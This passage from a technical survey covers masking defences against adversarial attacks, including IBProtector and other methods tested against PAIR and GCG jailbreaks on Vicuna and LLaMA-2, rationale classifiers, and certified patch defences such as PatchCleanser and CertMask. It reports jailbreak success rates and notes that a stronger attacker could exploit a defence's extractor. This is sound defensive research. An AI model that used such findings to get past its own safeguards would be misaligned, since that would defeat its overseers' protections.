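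In the adaptive test, the attacker ran PAIR against the model defended by IBProtector and revised each prompt up to 20 times. Against Vicuna, the attack succeeded on 52% of 50 requests, compared with 92% without a defence and 86% with Semantic Smooth. Against LLaMA-2, it succeeded on 36%, down from 52% without a defence. IBProtector therefore makes the attack harder, but the 52% success rate on Vicuna is far above the 19.2% in the main test. This attacker learned only from the model's replies, and one with the extractor's weights might do better because it could calculate which tokens the extractor would keep.

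### Predicting from selected words

Text classifiers give a clearer measure of accuracy because each input has a correct label. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers made of two networks. The first selects some words or sentences, called the rationale, and the second predicts the label from the rationale alone.

They tested two kinds. VIB trains with a divergence like IBProtector's and keeps a fixed share of the text at test time. SPECTRA limits how much the selection may contain. The attack adds one sentence that looks like evidence but does not change the correct answer, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review. Each cell gives the score on clean text, then the score on attacked text:

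| Task | Share kept | Classifier with full text | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts (FEVER) | 40% | 90.7, 77.9 | 87.8, 82.6 | 84.0, 76.5 |
| Yes/no questions (MultiRC) | 20% | 70.7, 63.0 | 65.4, 63.6 | 63.8, 63.3 |
| Finding answers (SQuAD) | 70% | 87.2, 59.1 | 77.1, 56.5 | 65.5, 45.5 |
| Beer reviews | 10% | 93.8, 59.5 | 93.8, 88.0 | 95.4, 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 15% | 99.5, 79.3 | 94.0, 59.3 | 94.5, 51.3 |

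Chen and colleagues measure robustness by how far the score drops under attack, and by that measure selection helps on four of the five tasks. It does less well when judged by the score on attacked text, where VIB beats the full-text classifier on three tasks and SPECTRA beats it on two. On SQuAD, the scores of both drop by less than the full-text model's only because they start much lower.

The beer and hotel results differ so much because of which words the first network selects. The hotel task is to judge cleanliness. When Chen and colleagues added "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean" to a review, VIB selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. With "old" or "new", it did so half of the time. When the sentence added to a beer review was about tea, VIB selected "horrible" or "fabulous" only 20.5% of the time. A mask that keeps 15% of the words can make such an attack stronger, because fewer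 of the review's original words remain to outweigh the misleading adjective.

For FEVER, the results show separately what happens when the mask hides the attack and when it hides the evidence. These are VIB's figures with the added sentence at the beginning:

| Evidence | Added sentence | Share of cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Hidden | 32% | 91.1% |
| Kept | Kept | 34% | 83.3% |
| Hidden | Hidden | 12% | 77.7% |
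| Hidden | Kept | 22% | 73.6% |

When the evidence is visible, accuracy is about 8 points higher if the attack is hidden. Hiding the evidence is associated with a drop of 10 to 13 points. The four groups contain different texts, so some of these gaps may reflect differences in difficulty. Still, a mask that often hides the evidence along with the attack could easily reduce accuracy overall.

Training VIB on sentences that people had marked as evidence raised its clean accuracy on FEVER from 87.8% to 90.2%, but lowered its accuracy under attack from 82.6% to 81.4%. The network kept both the evidence and the sentence added by the attack more often.

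Chen and colleagues achieved a larger improvement by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and teaching the first network to leave them out. This raised VIB's accuracy on attacked FEVER texts from 82.6% to 87.0% and lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. Like MaskNet, the network learned what to hide by training on examples of text that does not belong, and a larger size penalty was not necessary.

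Chen and colleagues left out attacks that used the classifier's gradients because they "would probably break all models". A correct label also does not prove that an attack left the selection unchanged. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) describes attacks that change which words the first network selects without changing the prediction. Adversarial training did not significantly reduce the problem.

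### Separating features instead of compressing them

The information bottleneck, the principle behind IBProtector and VIB, compresses an input X into features R while keeping what predicts the label Y. It minimises

−I(Y; R) + β · I(X; R)

The second term penalises everything that R retains about the input. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Text Defense*, object that this also removes features that are robust and useful. They add a second set of features, N, and minimise

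−I(Y; R) − I(X; N, Y) + I(N; R)

The first term rewards R for predicting the label. The next rewards N for containing the information needed, along with the label, to reconstruct the input. In practice, the network reconstructs the average of the words' internal representations, which is easier than reconstructing the text. The last term penalises overlap between R and N, so R can be as large as necessary if it does not repeat what is in N. At test time the defence discards N and classifies the text from R, so it hides internal features rather than words.

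The table compares this with BERT, a standard language network, and with an ordinary bottleneck. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words:

| Texts | BERT | Ordinary bottleneck | Disentangled bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 94.8%, 18.0% | 95.1%, 70.8% | 94.5%, 78.0% |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 91.6%, 5.6% | 91.5%, 24.2% | 91.2%, 29.1% |
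| Short film reviews (MR) | 83.9%, 8.7% | 84.2%, 20.6% | 84.2%, 31.4% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 92.2%, 1.2% | 93.8%, 57.4% | 93.5%, 71.6% |

The ordinary bottleneck's compression barely lowers clean accuracy on any of the four sets, and on three of them it scores higher than BERT. Under attack, the disentangled version does better on all four, by 5 to 14 points. But under PWWS, another word-replacement attack, it scores 46.8% on the long reviews, while the ordinary bottleneck scores 53.2%.

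The second set of features, N, may explain only a small part of the robustness. When Xu, Yang and colleagues removed that half of the network, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 29.3% to 27.4%. These figures closely match the SST-2 row, where BERT has 5.6%. If they do come from SST-2, most of the improvement over BERT remains without N. The remaining improvement may come from the defence adding random noise to R, in an amount that Xu, Yang and colleagues tuned. For the ablation, they do not report clean accuracy.

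The method also lowered the success rate of jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, from 88% to 78% for PAIR and from 100% to 72% for GCG, and the model still answered 98% of harmless questions. IBProtector achieved much larger reductions, but on a bigger version of Vicuna and with different prompts.

### Changing the weights

Papers on recent defences seldom report how clean and robust accuracy change with the weight of a size or binarisation penalty. The disentangled bottleneck has no such weight, because its three loss terms count equally. *Adversarial Pixel Masking* has none either.

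The closest recent evidence on size penalties comes from a method for explaining classifiers. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-100 with each loss term removed in turn. Accuracy was highest without the size penalty, but the masks were almost uniformly white and hid very little. Removing the smoothness penalty lowered accuracy and made the masks noisier. The experiment had no attacker, so it shows only how a size penalty affects accuracy on clean images.

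*Divide and Conquer* (2025) does measure robustness, but it varies a threshold instead of a loss weight. This diffusion defence adds strong noise to the regions that matter most to the classifier and weaker noise elsewhere. Raising the threshold shrinks the strongly noised area and steadily raises clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is low at both ends, because a small area leaves too much of the attack intact and a large one damages the object. The best threshold was about 0.8.

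Liu, Wang and colleagues varied all three settings of IBProtector's loss, using PAIR attacks on Vicuna-13B. Changing the smoothness weight λ from 0 to 100 made little difference. When they varied α from 0 to 50, the model answered far fewer harmless questions at the high end. The one-token formula for IBProtector's divergence suggests why. With r = 0.5, a token that lowers the classification loss by 0.3 stays visible 99.8% of the time at α = 0.05, 65% at α = 0.5 and about 50% at α = 50, where the learned mask is close to random.

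Lowering r reduced both successful jailbreaks and answers to harmless questions. It sometimes made the model reply that the prompt was unclear. Such replies usually begin with an apology, so the test counts them as blocked attacks if the prompt was a jailbreak and as refusals if it was harmless.

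## Masking with certified guarantees

A masking defence can certify its predictions by counting how many masks could leave any part of the attack visible. This works for sparse and patch attacks, which leave most pixels unaltered, and it allows us to calculate how much the defence has to hide.

### Counting the masks that miss the attack

Levine and Feizi tested a defence called randomised ablation on heavily masked digits. It keeps k of an image's d pixels, chosen at random, and hides the rest. A base classifier trained on images masked the same way then labels the result. The defence repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common label.

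Suppose an attacker alters p pixels. If a mask hides all p of them, the masked copy is the same as it would have been without the attack, and so is the base classifier's answer. The attack can only affect copies that show at least one altered pixel. Their share is

D = 1 − C(d − p, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. Take an image of ten pixels, with masks that show two of them and an attacker who alters one. There are 45 possible masks and 36 of them miss the altered pixel, so D is 9/45, or 20%.

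The attack can therefore lower the correct label's share of the votes by at most D. If that share is above 1/2 + D on the clean image, it stays above 1/2 under any attack on p pixels, so the correct label still wins. In the example, the correct label needs more than 70% of the votes. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which a single visible altered pixel always lets the attacker choose the answer. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence except which masks it will draw.

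Nobody can check every mask, because there are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 pixels from the 784 in an MNIST digit. Levine and Feizi use 1,000 random masks to find the leading label and 10,000 more to estimate its share of the votes. They then use a lower bound on that share, which holds with 95% confidence for each image.

### The calculation for 25 altered pixels

A patch of 5 by 5 pixels alters 25 pixels. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, report how randomised ablation copes with that budget on MNIST. The second and third columns below come from the formula, and the last two are their measurements:

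| Pixels shown | D | Share of votes needed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 65% | 32.4% | 7.58% |
| 10 | 28% | 78% | 75.0% | 5.40% |
| 15 | 39% | 89% | 86.3% | 4.34% |
| 20 | 48% | 98% | 90.4% | 0.10% |
| 25 | 56% | 106% | 93.2% | 0% |

Showing more pixels makes the classifier more accurate but also makes the masks more likely to show part of the attack. At 25 visible pixels, the correct label would need 106% of the votes, so even a perfect classifier could not be certified. The limit for this budget is 21 visible pixels, where the label needs about 99.8% of the votes.

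None of these settings is useful, because every certified accuracy in the table is lower than that of a classifier in the same paper that receives only a single block of at most 3 by 3 pixels and must always output a digit. That classifier's clean and certified accuracy are both 10.8%, as they would be if it gave every image the same answer.

Randomised ablation does much better when the attacker can alter fewer pixels. In the next table, the last column gives the largest number of altered pixels at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%:

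| Pixels shown | Clean accuracy | Altered pixels certified for half of the digits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 7 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 60 | 97.8% | 7 |
| 80 | 98.4% | 5 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

Up to about 45 visible pixels, showing more of the digit improves both columns, because the base classifier's gain in accuracy on the copies outweighs the rise in D. Beyond 45, the classifier already gets most copies right, and D grows faster than its accuracy. With 100 visible pixels, the formula rules out certificates against more than five altered pixels, even for a perfect base classifier.

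The best masking rate depends on how many pixels the attacker can alter. It is 94% for eight pixels, while for 25 pixels, hiding more than 99% of the image gave the highest certified accuracy.

Heavy masking reduces clean accuracy much more on CIFAR-10. Showing 75 of 1,024 pixels gives 78.3% clean accuracy and certifies half of the images against seven altered pixels. Showing 150 pixels raises clean accuracy to 85.2% but lowers the certificate to four pixels. In a test of 400 ImageNet images, showing 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gives 61.0% clean accuracy and a certificate against 16 altered pixels.

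Some of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10 may come from the training rather than from the hidden pixels. With 75 pixels visible, the base classifier labelled 99.3% of masked training images correctly but only 74.1% of masked test images. It had memorised the training set, even though the same masked copy almost never appeared twice during training. A larger network reached 75.2% on the test images, so it may be possible to improve accuracy without revealing more pixels.

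Levine and Feizi also attacked the MNIST defence that leaves 45 pixels visible, using a method that needs only the classifier's answers. The attack had to alter 31 pixels in the median image, compared with 9 for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence. The median certificate covers only 8 altered pixels. Levine and Feizi tested the attack on only 275 digits, because the defence had to classify 10,000 masked copies of an image for each answer.

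### Blocks and bands

A patch is easier to avoid than 25 scattered pixels because its pixels are next to each other. Scattering the visible pixels at random loses this advantage, since each one could separately land on the patch. Levine and Feizi therefore group the visible pixels together too. Block smoothing shows one square of s by s pixels and hides the rest of the image, while band smoothing shows one strip s columns wide.

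If the patch has side a and the image is w pixels wide and h pixels high, the share of masks that show part of the patch is

- for bands: (a + s − 1) / w
- for blocks: (a + s − 1)² / (w · h)

On MNIST, a band two columns wide shows 56 pixels and touches a 5 by 5 patch in 6 of the band's 28 possible positions, or 21%. A mask showing 56 randomly scattered pixels would include part of the patch 85% of the time.

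With only 28 positions, the defence can classify the image in all of them, so its guarantee is certain instead of holding with 95% confidence. It can also compare the exact votes for the top two labels. On a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image with bands four columns wide, a 5 by 5 patch touches 8 of the 32 bands. In each of these, the attacker can move a vote from the leading label to a rival, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. If "dog" has 22 votes and "cat" has 5, the attacker can reduce the lead to 14 against 13, and "dog" still wins. The simpler rule of 1/2 + D would require more than 24 votes for "dog", so it would not certify this image.

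The width of the band sets the balance between clean and certified accuracy. These results are for a 5 by 5 patch:

| Visible columns | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | MNIST, clean | MNIST, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.6% | 50.9% | 93.2% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 77.7% | 54.1% | 96.8% | 53.2% |
| 4 | 84.0% | 58.1% | 97.9% | 33.0% |
| 6 | 87.9% | 56.3% | 98.3% | 21.5% |
| 8 | 90.7% | 52.9% | 98.7% | 11.5% |

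On CIFAR-10, visible bands narrower than four columns give lower clean and certified accuracy than a four-column band. Widening the band from four to eight columns raises clean accuracy by 6.6 points and lowers certified accuracy by 5.2, which might be worthwhile if attacks are rare. On MNIST, widening it from two to eight raises clean accuracy by only 1.9 points and lowers certified accuracy by about 42. With eight visible columns, the correct digit needs a lead of 24 votes out of 28, which is probably rare because many bands near the edge contain little of the digit.

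Blank bands were a problem even with narrow masks, because a base classifier that must always choose a digit votes for an arbitrary one when it sees only a black strip. Levine and Feizi let the classifier abstain when no class scored above a threshold, which raised the best certified accuracy for bands on MNIST from 22.2% to 53.2%. Abstaining made little difference on CIFAR-10, where no strip is blank.

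The best band width hardly changed with patch size, so one trained classifier can work for several patch sizes. But the guarantee covers only patches. Under a dense attack, the band defence was somewhat less accurate than an undefended network.

On ImageNet, showing 25 of 224 columns gave 44.6% clean accuracy and 13.9% certified accuracy against a 42-by-42-pixel patch. The low clean accuracy is a serious drawback. Each vote comes from a strip that may contain little or none of the object.

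PatchGuard, a later defence, applies a similar idea to a network's internal features. Each feature depends only on a small region of the image, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of them. PatchGuard then masks and combines the features to limit the influence of the corrupted ones. This raised certified accuracy, but the features still contain only local evidence, and clean accuracy on ImageNet stayed at about 55%.

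### Two rounds of small masks

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides a small square of the input and shows everything else. Because the patch's location is unknown, the defence tries a grid of masks large enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

If neighbouring masks in a row start *t* pixels apart and the patch is *a* pixels wide, each mask must be at least *a* + *t* − 1 pixels wide. Otherwise, a patch could lie partly outside two neighbouring masks, so that neither covers it completely. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, six mask positions in each direction require steps of 33 pixels and masks of 64 by 64. Each mask then has four times the area of the patch and hides 8% of the image.

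Covering the patch is not enough, because the defence has to know which mask did so. If one mask produces "dog" and 35 produce "cat", the first may have hidden a patch that makes the classifier say "cat". Or the picture may show a cat, and the mask may have hidden its face. PatchCleanser settles this with a second round:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
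2. Otherwise, take a mask whose answer differs from the most common one. Leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn.
3. If every image with two masks gets the same answer as that first mask alone, return that answer. If not, try the next mask that disagreed.
4. If none of them passes, return the most common answer from the first round.

If the first mask covers the patch, the rest of the image is clean, so adding a second mask seldom changes the predicted label. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will cover it and usually restore the correct label, so the predictions no longer all agree.

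"Seldom" and "usually" become "never" and "always" if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs and 36 single masks, or 666 cases. An image that passes all 666 has a certificate, because the defence cannot return a wrong label at any step:

- If all the first-round answers agree, one of them comes from a mask that covers the patch. That answer is correct, so they all are.
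- If a mask passes the second round, one of the images with two masks has its patch covered. Its answer is correct, and so is the answer that it agrees with.
- If no mask passes, the most common first-round answer must be correct. If it were wrong, the mask that covers the patch would have disagreed with it and passed the second round.

The proof places no limit on what the patch contains or what the attacker knows. For a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, Xiang and colleagues report these results:

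| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi's smoothing | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard, best version | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser, ResNet | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| PatchCleanser, vision transformer | 83.9% | 62.1% |

The undefended vision transformer scores 84.8%, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is also higher than the clean accuracy of either earlier method. Hiding about 90% of the image is far more than necessary against a single patch of known size. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which adapts PatchCleanser to multi-label images, still calls PatchCleanser the state of the art for single-label images.

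Clean accuracy is higher than certified accuracy because it does not require all 666 answers to be correct. If one mask hides a dog's head and the answer becomes "fox", the defence still returns "dog" as long as some second mask changes "fox" to anything else. But the image has lost its certificate. If each of the 666 answers were independently correct 99.9% of the time, only 51% of images would pass. (The answers are not independent, because the same few images cause most of the errors.)

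### What PatchCleanser needs to know

The defender has to estimate the patch's size in advance, and the guarantee fails if the patch is larger than the masks can cover. Overestimating is fairly safe. When Xiang and colleagues assumed a patch with four times the true area, clean accuracy barely changed and certified accuracy was still better than that of the earlier defences.

Larger patches need larger masks, which lower certified accuracy. For the vision transformer on ImageNet, it is 66.4% for a patch covering 1% of the image, 59.0% for 3%, 46.1% for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% for one of 112 by 112. Clean accuracy is still above 80% for the largest patch. But that patch covers a quarter of the image and could hide the object completely, in which case the certified label may no longer fit the image.

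Certified accuracy also depends on which patch shapes the defence must cover. The defence needs masks for six shapes, from a thin horizontal strip to a thin vertical one, to cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image's area. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for a square patch to 49.8% for any such rectangle.

With two patches, each round has to use pairs of masks, and the certificate has to cover every combination of up to four masks. A grid of 36 masks would then require checking 66,711 combinations instead of 666. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one patch of 2%.

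A defence that only has to detect a patch needs just one round of masks. The earlier method Minority Reports works this way and reaches 74.3% certified accuracy against a 2% patch. Its guarantee is weaker because it may raise an alarm instead of returning a label, and an attacker can trigger the alarm every time.

### Larger masks make certificates harder to get

A defender can save time by using fewer masks, but each must be larger. With 36 masks, PatchCleanser takes 672 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph and has 83.8% clean accuracy and 62.2% certified accuracy. The fastest setting takes 79 milliseconds and has 82.7% clean accuracy and 44.3% certified accuracy. It presumably uses a grid of four masks, each measuring 128 by 128 pixels and hiding a third of the image. The larger masks lower clean accuracy by about 1 point and certified accuracy by about 18 points.

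In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a method that uses one round of masks. As the masks grew from 40 to 120 pixels across, certified accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 62% for a vision transformer, while clean accuracy stayed fairly stable. For a ResNet, as the masks grew from 56 to 88 to 120 pixels, certified accuracy fell from 68.5% to 61.4% to 54.3%, and clean accuracy from 81.7% to 79.9% to 79.5%.

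CertMask's certified accuracy figures are probably not guarantees in the same sense as PatchCleanser's, although they appear much higher. Against a 2% patch, CertMask reports 75.5% for the vision transformer, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

CertMask arranges its masks so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the predictions differ and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label, assuming those six predictions come from the masks that cover the patch. Otherwise, it returns the most common label. The theorems prove that enough masks cover the patch, but not that this voting rule returns the correct label.

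A patch could defeat the rule as described. Suppose the picture shows a dog, and the patch makes the classifier output "cat" under all but one of the masks that do not cover the patch. "Dog" then appears seven times instead of six. No label appears exactly six times, so the defence returns the most common answer, "cat". An attacker who knows the rule could aim for this result.

The reported certified accuracy is therefore better read as a measure of how well the classifier performs under single masks than as a lower bound on accuracy under attack. The effect of mask size is still informative, because larger masks hide more of the object in either method.

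CertMask also saves less time than it appears to. Its number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number, but CertMask uses many more masks. For a patch 32 pixels wide and masks 48 pixels wide, the setting in its main test, CertMask's formula gives 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser needs at most 666 predictions with its usual grid, and 36 when the first-round answers agree. CertMask would need 4,704 predictions with masks 40 pixels wide, and 48 predictions with masks 120 pixels wide.

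### Training on the defence's own masks

A classifier that handles masked images better can be certified on more images, without any change to the defence. Xiang and colleagues already train their classifiers on images with two large squares missing. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) looks for better ways to choose the hidden squares. Lyu and colleagues report that the best earlier result for a vision transformer came from this kind of training, which gave 64.9% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image and 82.4% clean accuracy. Certified accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with the original PatchCleanser, and clean accuracy was 1.5 points lower.

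Training matters far more for traffic signs, because a small symbol in the middle decides the class. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* applies PatchCleanser to German signs. For 32×32-pixel images and a 5×5 patch, the grid has 36 masks of 9×9 pixels. A small network with ordinary training misclassifies about 3% of signs when one mask is near the border, but 50% to 59% when one of the four central masks is applied. Speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate.

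Mask-aware training uses only masked signs. Each training image has two masks from the defence's own grid, and half of the time one of them is restricted to the 16 central positions. The grid, the two rounds and the certificate are unchanged, so the proof still applies.

| Network and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Certified | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
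| Small network, ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

The ResNet gains 55 points of certified accuracy, slightly more than the small network, but loses 2.4 points of clean accuracy with the defence on. Most of the evidence needed to identify these signs must therefore have been visible around the masks, but the ordinary networks had not learned to use it. The loss of clean accuracy is larger when measured against an ordinary network without the defence, at 4.7 points for the small network and 5.5 for the ResNet.

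With ordinary training, the defence slightly reduced accuracy under attack. The attack left about three quarters of the signs correctly labelled, and the masks caused more errors than they prevented. A central mask can make an 80 sign look like a 30, and the defence returns "30" if that answer stays the same whichever second mask is added. With mask-aware training, the defence improved accuracy under attack.

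The study attacked only the undefended networks. It used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each network once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The patches were digital rather than printed stickers on real signs, and all the results come from one collection of signs. A network that has learned to rely on the area around the symbol might do worse on signs from elsewhere.

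### Random masks for ranked text

The counting argument also applies to words. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to protect a search engine that ranks documents by how well they match a query. The attacker edits a low-ranked document to push it into the top ten. The defence makes many copies of the text with random words masked, compares the documents in pairs, and takes a vote on which one matches the query better.

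This method suits language models because many of them were trained to predict masked words in text. On MSMARCO, a standard collection of search queries, the defence lowered two measures of ranking quality by only 1% to 2%. It reduced the success rate of PRADA, an attack that replaces words, from 57.4% to 16.7%.

Liu and colleagues also report that they can certify more than 20% of the documents in the top ten against any change to up to 30% of their content. This is a very large budget, and Levine and Feizi's formula shows how strongly such a guarantee depends on the masking rate. In a document of 100 words, the chance that a copy shows at least one altered word is:

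| Words shown | 5 words altered | 30 words altered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 51% |
| 10 | 42% | 98% |
| 30 | 84% | almost 100% |

The simple certificate is possible only when this chance is below one half. If five words are altered, a copy can show ten words, provided at least 92% of the votes agree. If 30 words are altered, a copy can show only one, which is hardly enough to judge whether a document answers a query.

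A defence needs a tighter bound than the simple one to certify such large changes while showing a useful amount of text. *RobustMask* starts from the observation that a few altered words left unmasked usually do not mislead the model. This is plausible for attacks that depend on many words together, and it would explain the good results against PRADA. Levine and Feizi's certificate has to hide so much text because it does not assume this and counts every copy that shows even one altered word as lost.
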